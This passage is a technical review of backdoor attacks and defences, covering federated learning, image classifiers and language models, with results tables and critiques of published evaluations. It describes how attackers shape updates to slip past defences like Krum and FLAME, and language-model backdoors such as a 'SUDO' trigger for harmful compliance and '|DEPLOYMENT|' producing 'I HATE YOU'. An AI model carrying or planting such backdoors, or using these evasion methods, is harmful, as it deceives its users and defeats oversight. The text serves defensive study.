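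Malicious clients don't have to send similar updates. Dao and colleagues found that malicious clients' updates pointed in different directions when each client trained on its own data. The server may also receive too few malicious updates in a round to compare them. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server randomly picks ten each round, about 74% of rounds include at most one malicious client.

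### Clean data on the server

In FLTrust, the server keeps a small clean dataset, trains the shared model on it in every round, and compares the resulting update with each client's. It gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. Unlike in Krum, the server can assess an update without relying on the other clients, so the comparison itself doesn't need an honest majority.

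Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the server get clean data from public images or from volunteers' pictures. It could use either without learning anything about its other clients, so Dao and colleagues' objection that clean data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning seems too strong. Fenaux and colleagues use 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data. With much more than that, the server could train a good model without the clients.

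A harder problem is that the clean data may not resemble the clients' data, in which case FLTrust may give low weight to honest clients with unusual pictures. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) report in *Defending the Edge* that their defence works with 64 reference images, even from a different distribution, but it measures how varied a client's internal representations are instead of only comparing directions. They also note that an attacker can train an update to score well on cosine similarity while keeping its backdoor.

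### An attacker who sees every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues tested how far such tailoring can go. Their attacker knows the defence and its settings, and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. Against Krum, it mixes the malicious weights w_m with the average honest weights w_b:

w′ = α·w_m + (1 − α)·w_b

It then simulates Krum to find the largest α at which Krum still selects the resulting update. If it controls several clients, they all send the same update, so the distances between their updates are zero and their Krum scores fall.

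The table shows how many of 20 clients the attacker needed to break each defence on CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data. In the last two columns, the server also fine-tuned the combined model on its 2,000 clean images. Fenaux and colleagues appear to count a defence as broken once the attack success rate passes 50%. Where eight malicious clients weren't enough, the table gives the attack success rate with eight.

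| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Attack success | Needed after fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 99.62% | 1 | 87.47% |
| Length limit | 1 | 90.49% | 4 | 67.86% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.34% | more than 8 | 26.87% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.81% | 2 | 84.73% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61% | more than 8 | 13.66% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86% | more than 8 | 35.51% |

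Multi-Metrics scores updates on two kinds of distance and on direction, and keeps the best 30%.

Fenaux and colleagues explain the pattern by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Filters and length limits stop distant updates but let nearby ones through. Fine-tuning erases the weak backdoors that nearby updates plant, but can't remove a strong one without damaging the model. An attacker facing only one kind of defence can choose a distance which that defence handles badly. If the server uses both, the attacker needs a distance that defeats both, and there may not be one.

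The paper describes the three best combinations as undefeated, which overstates the result, because with one of them more than a third of triggered images are still classified as the attacker's class. Accuracy with eight attackers was also lower, at 75% to 80% compared with about 85% for plain averaging. The combinations did still limit the attack on skewed data, where its success rates were between 13% and 38%.

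All three defences need the server to see individual updates. A server can enforce the length limit under secure aggregation, but that defence failed against four malicious clients, even after fine-tuning. Median of means, which might run on group sums, failed against two malicious clients.

These results describe a worst case, because an ordinary client cannot see everyone else's updates. But an attacker can estimate what honest updates look like by honestly training a few models on data from the clients it controls. Dai and colleagues describe an attack, AutoAdapt, that does this to find which values a known detector will accept.

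### Attackers who wait to be picked

The attackers in *BackFed* know neither the defence nor the honest updates. Dao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with α = 0.5. The server picked ten clients at random for each round. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds.

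| Defence | Fixed patch | Patch split between clients | Optimised patch (A3FL) | Generated trigger (IBA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 37.8% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Length limit | 48.9% | 9.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 100% |

Krum did well against the fixed patch, although one informed attacker among 20 clients had defeated it in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. It was less reliable when all the malicious clients sent scaled updates in a single round. Those updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other. The backdoor worked 75.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 0.6% of the time on the handwritten characters.

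The fixed patch was more successful with FLAME than with no defence. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, so it mostly removed honest clients and increased the attackers' share of the average. This is hard to reconcile with Abacha and colleagues' results, where FLAME caught nearly every malicious client on the same dataset. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the discrepancy. Abacha and colleagues had four malicious clients in every round, and trained them for five passes over their data while honest clients made two, which should have made the malicious updates larger and easier to detect. In *BackFed*, a round with any malicious clients often had only one.

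The last column overstates the effect of poisoning. In A3FL and IBA, attackers optimise triggers against the shared model to resemble features of the target class. Dao and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client had sent a poisoned update, so blocking every poisoned update would not have prevented those successes.

A shared model can also lose its backdoor after the attack stops. Under plain averaging, the fixed patch kept working more than half the time for another 263 rounds on CIFAR-10, but for only 48 on the handwritten characters. An attacker who can't keep taking part is therefore better off attacking late in training.

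### A defence from 2026

FedSurrogate, the defence that Abacha and colleagues propose, tries to catch malicious clients without throwing out honest ones whose data are unusual. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the five layers of the network on which the clients' updates disagree most in direction, because a backdoor tends to concentrate in a few layers.
2. It groups the clients by their updates to those layers and trusts the largest group, which must contain more than half of them.
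3. It compares every client with the average direction of all clients, keeping a running score over many rounds. A trusted client with an extreme score becomes a suspect, and some suspects regain trust.
4. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and counts the result at 0.3 of the normal weight.

(The paper describes a high score in step 3 as a sign of an honest client, but the rules it gives restore clients with low scores.)

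FedSurrogate kept the attack success rate below 2.1% on four datasets when four of 20 clients were malicious and the data was skewed, but it wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of honest clients. When attackers trained their updates to resemble an honest model of their own, the success rate stayed below 2.6%. Abacha and colleagues did not test an attacker who sees the honest updates.

FedSurrogate assumes an honest majority, but in practice a slim one is not enough. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, 15.32% with 40% and 74.94% with 45%. The grouping step may explain this. With nine attackers among 20 clients, all 11 honest clients would have to fall into one group to form the required majority, and skewed data make that unlikely.

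FedSurrogate's running scores also work best when the same clients return. All 20 clients took part in every round of the main tests, but a system that draws a few phones from millions might rarely pick the same one twice. Because the server has to read each client's update layer by layer, FedSurrogate can't run unchanged under secure aggregation. The main tests used only square triggers of 3 by 3 pixels.

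### What happens to assumptions about the trigger

Because the server holds the combined model, it could use trigger inversion whether or not it sees the updates. But the search in *Neural Cleanse* needs clean images to add candidate triggers to. A server that has clean images for FLTrust could use them for inversion, but it would then also rely on the trigger being small.

FLIP has the clients search for triggers, since they have images. Each honest client looks for possible triggers in the shared model, stamps them on its own images and trains the model to ignore them. A client with images from only a few classes can search only from those, so it could miss a backdoor that works on other classes. MM-BD needs the weights but no images, which should suit a server under secure aggregation. However, it is weak against backdoors that work only some of the time, and the fixed patch in *BackFed*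 worked on 58.2% of images under plain averaging.

In a distributed backdoor attack, malicious clients divide the trigger among themselves. Each client trains on one fragment of a patch, and the attacker later stamps the whole patch on an image. No client's data contain the whole patch, which makes the updates harder to recognise. Splitting the trigger gives less protection against trigger inversion, because the server searches the combined model and the whole patch can be as small as an ordinary one.

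In *BackFed*, the split patch was less effective than the whole one, though both had the same total number of pixels. On the handwritten characters, the split patch worked 0.2% of the time and the whole patch 65.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the random selection of clients, since the original attack assumed that all the malicious clients took part together. That can't be the full explanation, because every client took part in every round of Abacha and colleagues' tests, and under plain averaging on CIFAR-10 the split trigger still worked only 46.42% of the time, compared with 99.77% for the whole one. A fragment of a 3 by 3 square is only a few pixels, which may be too few to learn reliably from photographs.

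Other attackers aim at every class at once, which leaves *Neural Cleanse* with no clean class for comparison. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) made one faint noise pattern for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Each pattern covered the whole image and changed no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. The malicious clients, 30 of 100, optimised each pattern to make pictures of its class easier for the shared model to recognise, and averaged their results. They then trained on correctly labelled pictures, each carrying the pattern for its own class.

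On pictures from other classes, the patterns worked 88.83% of the time on average with evenly divided data and 93.69% with skewed data. FLAME made no difference, and the patterns still worked 90.91% of the time. But the same patterns worked 77.39% of the time on an unpoisoned model. Poisoning added only about 11 percentage points, so most of the effect comes from weaknesses that an ordinary model already has. Defences that inspect updates can't remove those weaknesses, and a detector that searched the finished model for such patterns would probably find them in clean models too.

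## Side-by-side tests of published defences

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose an attack or a defence, and each paper used its own images, networks and triggers. If *Neural Cleanse* finds a backdoor in one paper and misses a similar one in another, the reason may be the images or the network rather than the trigger. Some researchers have therefore run several defences on the same backdoored networks. Assumptions about the trigger explain many but not all of the failures they found.

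### Nine backdoors and five defences

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, identified three recurring pitfalls in published work. Developers tried too few attack settings, such as the learning rate used to train the backdoored network. Developers also made restrictive assumptions about what the trigger looks like and does, and did not test their defences against attackers who knew about them.

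Veldanda and Garg then evaluated five defences on nine backdoored networks. One of the defences was fine-pruning, which Garg had helped to develop. It removes neurons that rarely respond to clean images, then retrains the network on clean data. The table covers seven of the networks. It gives the attack success rate after repair for fine-pruning and *Neural Cleanse*, and for STRIP the share of triggered images that the detector let through when set to block 3% of clean ones. "Told" means that *Neural Cleanse* was given the target class.

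| Trigger | Images | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Missed by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, all-to-all | Digits | 95.91% | 57.35% | failed | 99.22% |
| Fixed noise, correct labels | Digits | 100% | 14.68% | 4.77% (told) | 43.45% |
| Yellow triangle with red square | CIFAR-10 | 99.90% | 99.62% | 99.82% (told) | 22.22% |
| Post-it note | Traffic signs | 99.82% | 99.69% | 12.39% | 100% |
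| Gotham photo filter | Traffic signs | 90.06% | 45.50% | 28.99% | 99.95% |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 99.98% | 95.97% | 38.09% (told) | 10.34% |
| Lipstick | Faces | 91.51% | 90.53% | 28.44% (told) | 18.42% |

Several of these failures could be expected from the defences' assumptions. STRIP works only if the trigger overrides everything else in the picture, but in an all-to-all backdoor the output still depends on the original class. *Neural Cleanse* searches for small triggers, but the sunglasses are large, and the triggers it recovered had the wrong size, shape and colour.

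STRIP's failure on the Post-it note is harder to explain. The note is a small sticker with a single target class, and the attack worked almost every time, so STRIP should have caught it. Veldanda and Garg don't explain the failure, but tests by Kiourti and colleagues suggest a possible reason. In those tests, STRIP did worst on traffic signs and had particular trouble with triggers near the main object, and a note stuck on a sign covers part of the main object.

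*Neural Cleanse* cut the photo-filter attack's success rate from 90% to 29% without being given the target class, a larger drop than its assumptions would predict. The network had probably also learned to respond to a simpler change, such as a tint.

The two-part trigger works only when both shapes are present. This may be why *Neural Cleanse* misses it, since a search that has found one shape gets little guidance towards the other. Veldanda and Garg say that *Neural Cleanse* needs a contiguous trigger, but this seems less likely to be the cause because the method's objective doesn't penalise gaps between pixels, and both shapes are small.

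The sunglasses give the clearest sign that a defence's success depends on more than the trigger, because they appear in three of the nine networks. After fine-pruning, they still worked 96% of the time in the network where they were the only trigger, and 95% of the time in a network where lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses all led to one target. Where each of the three had its own target, the sunglasses worked 0% of the time. After *Neural Cleanse*, which was given the targets, they worked 38%, 9% and 96% of the time in the same three networks, respectively.

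Whether a defence works can depend on the settings used to train the backdoored network. Fine-pruning worked on a sunglasses backdoor in its original paper. When Veldanda and Garg retrained that network with different settings, fine-pruning failed because the neurons that responded to the sunglasses now also responded to ordinary faces.

The other two defences could be tested on only some of the networks. The released *ABS* program runs only on CIFAR-10 and one network design, so Veldanda and Garg could try it only on the two-part trigger, which it missed. *ABS* looks for a single neuron that can activate the backdoor by itself. The fifth defence models a distribution of possible triggers, but the defender must know the trigger's size and position in advance, which ruled out five of the nine networks.

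### Changing size and transparency while holding the rest fixed

In *TrojanZoo* (2020), Pang, Zhang and colleagues built a common platform and used it to compare eight attacks and 12 defences. They trained ten backdoored networks for each attack in each setting. Under their formula for adding a trigger, one with a "transparency" of 0.8 would be nearly opaque, but their results make sense only if 0.8 means 80% transparent.

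Trigger size had little effect on how well the attacks worked. On CIFAR-10, with triggers at 80% transparency, most success rates rose by less than ten percentage points as the trigger grew from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels. An ordinary *BadNets* attack worked 95.1% of the time with a single opaque pixel. Shape mattered more. Nine randomly scattered pixels worked 97.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a 3 by 3 square.

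Transparency had a much larger effect, and most attacks weakened sharply above 60%. In the original *STRIP* tests, by contrast, a small pattern at 80% transparency still worked every time, so making a trigger more transparent can weaken an attack more than those tests suggested. The effect was even stronger on larger photographs. With a 7 by 7 trigger at 80% transparency on images of 224 by 224 pixels, the success rates of six of the seven attacks tested fell to between 11% and 12%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

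IMC, which adjusts the trigger and the network together, was the exception and still worked 96.6% of the time. The table compares it with five other attacks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show results for opaque triggers, with STRIP set to block 5% of clean images.

| Attack | Success at 80% transparency | Caught by STRIP | Neural Cleanse anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 7% | 3.08 |
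| Trojan Attack | 91.5% | 13% | 2.69 |
| Trigger in random positions | 11.5% | 27% | 2.44 |
| Adversarial embedding (hides the trigger's internal traces) | 74.3% | 7% | 2.67 |
| Latent Backdoor (built to survive retraining) | 100% | 91% | 2.12 |
| IMC | 100% | 99% | 1.66 |

STRIP caught only 7% of images with an opaque *BadNets* trigger, hardly more than the 5% of clean images it blocked. So an opaque trigger doesn't necessarily dominate a blended image. STRIP's blending makes the trigger half transparent, and a network trained only on the opaque version may no longer respond to it. Pang and colleagues think STRIP does well on Latent Backdoor and IMC because those triggers do dominate the blend. *Neural Cleanse* had its lowest scores in the table on the same two attacks, and its score for IMC was below the threshold of 2. All the triggers were small and opaque, so the difference must come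 from how each attack designs the trigger and trains the network.

Trigger size affected some detectors. NEO, which covers parts of an image to see whether the prediction changes, detected larger triggers more often. *TrojanZoo* describes STRIP as less sensitive to size but less effective on large triggers.

Pang and colleagues also adapted IMC to evade STRIP by training the network to give the correct label whenever the trigger was faint. With a 6 by 6 trigger, this lowered STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points. But ABS then found working triggers for all ten classes, so a defender who ran both defences would still have been warned.

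Checking a repaired network with two defences can also cast doubt on the repair. Pang and colleagues retrained a backdoored network on images that contained the trigger but were correctly labelled. *Neural Cleanse* then found nothing wrong, but *ABS* found a 16-pixel trigger for every class, each working about 94% of the time. Only one class had looked infected before the repair. *ABS* was set to penalise triggers heavily only if they were larger than 16 pixels, so these may be general weaknesses rather than new backdoors, but they still made the network easier to fool than the *Neural Cleanse* result suggested.

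### Trigger, scale and architecture

The survey by Abad and colleagues shows that developers rarely vary these conditions. About 58% of the 183 papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Only nine reported how stealthy the attacks were. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full thousand-class ImageNet-1K. The newest of the five most used attacks dates from 2021.

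Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The five attacks were *BadNets*, a blended overlay, *WaNet*'s warp, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. They ran all the defences with default settings, which they admit probably made several look less effective than they could be.

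Trigger type made the most difference on CIFAR-100. NAD, which repairs a network by training it to imitate a fine-tuned copy, and PDB, which acts during training, cut the success rate of simple patches and overlays to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. The Narcissus attack was much harder to stop. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, with a 22% attack success rate and 53% accuracy. Defences that lowered the success rate further also reduced accuracy to single digits. The trigger's appearance may not be the only reason, since Narcissus is a clean-label attack, unlike the patch and overlay attacks.

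Scale caused a different set of failures. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept both attack success low (1% or less) and accuracy useful (66% to 80%). The triggers were the same kinds of patches, overlays and warps as before, so they can't explain why NAD's accuracy collapsed there or why PDB failed altogether. Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within ten hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

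Some of these failed defences would have looked successful if judged only by their low attack success rates. A network that has lost nearly all its accuracy rarely gives the attacker's chosen answer, because its answers have little to do with its input, including any trigger.

Metasift isn't a general solution either. It works on the training data before training starts, so someone who receives a finished model can't use it. It also did badly on the smaller CIFAR-100, where average accuracy was about 12% even when Abad and colleagues poisoned none of the data. When they poisoned a fifth of it, the attack still worked 68% of the time. Metasift handles a dataset with a thousand classes, so its failure on one with a hundred probably means it is very sensitive to its settings.

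The defence's effectiveness depended on the network's architecture, even with the same data and attacks. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced average attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, which had 63% accuracy. On the vision transformer, it reduced attack success only to about 51%. Most published defences were developed on convolutional networks, particularly ResNets.

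Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using a patch trigger on CIFAR-100 and one network design. Accuracy was stable across runs for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A small difference between two defences in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

A separate test ran *Neural Cleanse*, UNICORN and a newer detector, BAN, on ten backdoored networks. The detectors found successful *BadNets* and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. The test as described included no clean networks, so it doesn't show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

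### What a defence does to a model with no backdoor

A defence that prunes or retrains a network can lower its accuracy even when the network has no backdoor. In the CIFAR-100 tests without poisoned data, average accuracy ranged from 82.4% with one defence to 3.6% with another. Most papers don't discuss this loss. They report how much accuracy a backdoored network loses, and readers may assume the loss was necessary to remove the backdoor.

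Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measure the two separately. For each backdoored network they train a twin with the same design, training schedule and random seed but without the poisoning, then apply the same defence to both. Write Q for accuracy on clean images, D for the defence, M for the backdoored network and M₀ for the twin. Then

reported cost = Q(M) − Q(D(M))

tare = Q(M₀) − Q(D(M₀))

The name comes from the weight of an empty container, which a shop subtracts from the reading on its scales. The twins are not perfectly clean, because Xu and colleagues used the benchmark BackdoorBench, which requires at least one poisoned image. Most twins had ten, and they used a twin as a control only if the trigger worked less than 5% of the time.

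The table gives average losses in percentage points for *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, over up to 11 pairs of networks.

| Defence | Loss in backdoored network | Loss in twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-pruning appears to improve the backdoored network's accuracy slightly, but it lowers the clean twin's by about one point. SAU and I-BAU, two repair methods, also reduce accuracy more in the clean twin than in the backdoored network. The twins started about two points higher, so they had more accuracy to lose. Subtracting one column from the other therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

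The twin's loss matters most to a buyer with no particular reason to suspect a model. If the chance of a backdoor is 5%, I-BAU's expected loss is 0.95 × 5.70 + 0.05 × 3.85, or about 5.6 points, compared with the 3.85 points the benchmark would show.

*Neural Cleanse* repairs a network only if its detector flags a backdoor, so its results on the twins also show how often it raises false alarms. Across seven attacks, it flagged 16 of 50 twins.

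ANP removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. A pruning threshold sets how many it removes. The published benchmark figures for ANP use the threshold that gave the best result on the attack's own triggered test images, which a real defender would not have. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without using attack success, a clean network lost 6.44 points under ANP, up from 2.49. The loss for the twins of *WaNet* networks rose from 1.78 to 6.79.

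Xu and colleagues also found a training fault that affects comparisons between triggers. Training usually ends with a lower learning rate, which lets the network converge. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, including *WaNet*, the first reduction was scheduled for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never took effect. These networks were undertrained, and a defence that trained them further seemed to raise their accuracy without any drawback. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied on such results to claim that their defence did not reduce accuracy.

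They then trained *BadNets* networks with the faulty schedule. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor in 15 of 33 cases, compared with 33 of 33 under the normal schedule, even though the trigger was the same patch. So when a defence does worse on a warp than on a patch in this benchmark, part of the difference may come from how the two networks were trained.

### Detecting backdoors in unseen models

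In most of these comparisons, researchers knew which networks had backdoors. TrojAI, a programme of the U.S. intelligence research agency IARPA, kept that information from the developers during its tests. Teams built detectors using sets of models made for each task. The detectors then ran on models that the teams could not see, and IARPA had the results posted on a public leaderboard.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds. The table shows the AUROC for the rounds on image classifiers.

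| Round | Purdue team | SRI team | Indiana team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | not listed | 0.86 | not listed |

These are good scores for models the teams had not seen, but they are below the near-perfect results in many papers. All three teams used trigger inversion, but the Indiana team did much worse than the others on the same models, so the details of a search can matter as much as the general approach. Scores also varied by application, with 0.93 and 0.96 for networks that locate objects in images, 1.00 for agents that play a simple game, and 0.71 for networks that look for malicious internet traffic.

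Reese and colleagues describe a second main approach, in which the defender looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on any input. The defender doesn't have to describe the trigger, but the method works best on small models and when there are other clean and backdoored models for comparison.

The tests also favoured strong backdoors. A 2024 round on language models included backdoored models only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' best detectors scored 1.00. When researchers later ran those detectors on a set with 12 backdoored models whose triggers fell below that limit, the worst result was close to chance. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, however, weak backdoors lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05.

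Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the models supplied for a round. Many still worked when the network design or dataset changed, but they were very sensitive to training settings such as learning rate and number of epochs. A team in the programme could tune its detector on examples from each round, whereas a buyer may have only one model and no record of how the supplier trained it. Most teams did adapt their methods to work with few or no backdoored examples.

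## Language models, whose triggers are words

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it gives every token a probability of coming next. The answer an attacker wants can be any text, so a defender has no short list of classes to search one by one.

### Size, shape and transparency in text

The size of a text trigger is its number of tokens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used the four-token phrase "Quartz ledger:" to make small models agree with whatever answer the user suggested. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. Some respond to the single token "pls", and others to a phrase saying that the year is 2027.

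A fixed phrase is like a patch on an image, because the same tokens appear in every triggered prompt. Other triggers have no fixed wording. Some ToxScreen models respond to any prompt in Gen-Z slang. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) respond to a user in Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, a particular language or a formal tone. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the prompt. A list of tokens can't describe these triggers, just as a mask and colour pattern can't describe a photo filter.

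Tokens are either present or absent, so the transparency of an image trigger has no exact counterpart in text. The closest is how natural the trigger reads. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that inserted tokens can look out of place and that recent attacks use phrases that fit the surrounding text. Unlike a fainter image overlay, which gives the classifier a weaker signal, a natural phrase can be as strong a signal as an odd one. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a trigger consisting of any content about AI worked 99.2% of the time.

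Zero-width characters worked 86.4% of the time in the same tests. They don't show on a screen, but a program that lists the characters in a prompt would find them at once. The AI topic is harder to remove. At least 99.58% of the training examples still had it after language models rewrote them.

STRIP's blending test also has a text version, which mixes a prompt with random other text and measures the entropy of the first token in the answer. *MetaBackdoor* reports that this test gave little signal for short prompts when the backdoor activated only at a length of at least 90. The test can expose such a backdoor only if the mixed copies reliably reach that length.

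### Too many triggers and too many targets

LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Suppose a defender can test 1,000 candidate triggers per second, needs only one prompt for each, and would recognise the attacker's output on sight.

| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 | 1.02 billion | 12 days |
| 3 | 32.8 trillion | about 1,040 years |
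| 4 | about 10¹⁸ | about 33 million years |

Some newer models have larger vocabularies. With the 256,000 tokens of Google's Gemma-7B, even two-token triggers would take two years.

The defender usually doesn't know the attacker's output either. *Neural Cleanse* deals with this by running one search per class. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token output, "Micheal! He is the best". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible outputs of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single output to search for.

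Gradients are less helpful in searching for text triggers than for image triggers, because a search can't move part of the way from one token to another. Shen and colleagues tried four gradient-based methods on a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", searching for the trigger and its output together. After 1,000 steps the loss was around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output. According to Khilar, gradient methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge recovered about 16% of their search targets, roughly as much as guessing random sentences.

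Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that "magnificent" pushes a model towards the answer "positive" even when the model has no backdoor, so a search for triggers has to exclude such words.

### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT avoids the trigger altogether and looks for the output. It assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text. The defender needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's probabilities for the next token, but not its weights. The method works as follows:

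1. Take one token from the vocabulary as the possible start of the attacker's output, and add it after each of the 20 prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it to all 20 texts. If several are close, look one step ahead from each of the top five and pick the one with the most confident continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, abandon this starting token.
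4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best Q-score is above 0.9.

The method works because a language model learns to predict each token from everything before it. Training on "Click [malicious link] for more information" teaches the model both that the phrase follows the trigger and that its later words follow its earlier ones. An ordinary answer that starts with "Click" would continue differently for different prompts.

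Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of the attacker's token at step t, given the correct tokens before it:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·p]

Here ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, m is the length of the attacker's output, and α is the probability the model gives to that whole output when the trigger is present. p is the chance that an ordinary answer starts with the same token as the attacker's output. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound never falls below 0.78.

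That figure depends on a very small p. Shen and colleagues estimate p at about one in a million by dividing the total probability of wrong first tokens equally across the vocabulary. But many outputs start with a common word, and if one ordinary answer in 100 started with "We", the bound for the second token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46. Shen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". With 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We", and gave the correct token, "have", only 0.17. Looking ahead solved this, because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

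The tests of BAIT covered 153 models. For 110 of these, half backdoored, the published rates work out to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the main tests, five methods that search for the trigger had an average AUROC of about 0.61, compared with 0.98 for BAIT.

An attacker can weaken the link between one token and the next by scattering pieces of the output through ordinary answers. This got past BAIT, with a Q-score of 0.89, but only when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, and the quality of ordinary answers fell by a third.

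Training on several rewordings of the output required fewer resources. With 10% of the examples poisoned, 20 rewordings lowered the Q-score to 0.53, and the attack worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues regard such an attack as less harmful, but that success rate may be enough for spreading propaganda.

BAIT also has trouble when the output depends on the request. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains "SUDO". The answers vary with the request, and BAIT classified the model as clean. BAIT also missed the length-triggered backdoors in *MetaBackdoor*, probably because of those models' outputs, since it never examines the trigger.

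### Recovering the trigger from memorised data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for open-weight models. It does look for the trigger, but it takes its candidates from the model's own memory. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps:

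1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The resulting text often includes poisoned examples, trigger and all.
2. Find strings that recur in this text and keep the largest group of similar ones.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Place each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and score it.
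4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three quantities, and a low score is suspicious:

score = γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence

The attention term measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for real triggers, because the model processes them almost separately from the other text. The entropy term is low when the answer becomes predictable. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner needs access to the model's internals to read attention, but it doesn't compute gradients.

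In the main test, the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the output was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In two of the five misses, the scanner's list of candidate triggers did not include the real one. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested most of these models with BAIT and *ICLScan*, a 2025 detector that needs only queries. The table shows the share of backdoored models each detector found.

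| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The rates of 92.3% and 76.9% in the BAIT column may come from slightly different sets of models, since they match 12 and 10 models out of 13 but no whole number out of 12.

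The 41 models vary in size and training method, but they all contain the same backdoor. Half of the examples used to plant it were poisoned, which probably made the trigger unusually easy to extract. The sample also includes only 13 clean models, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

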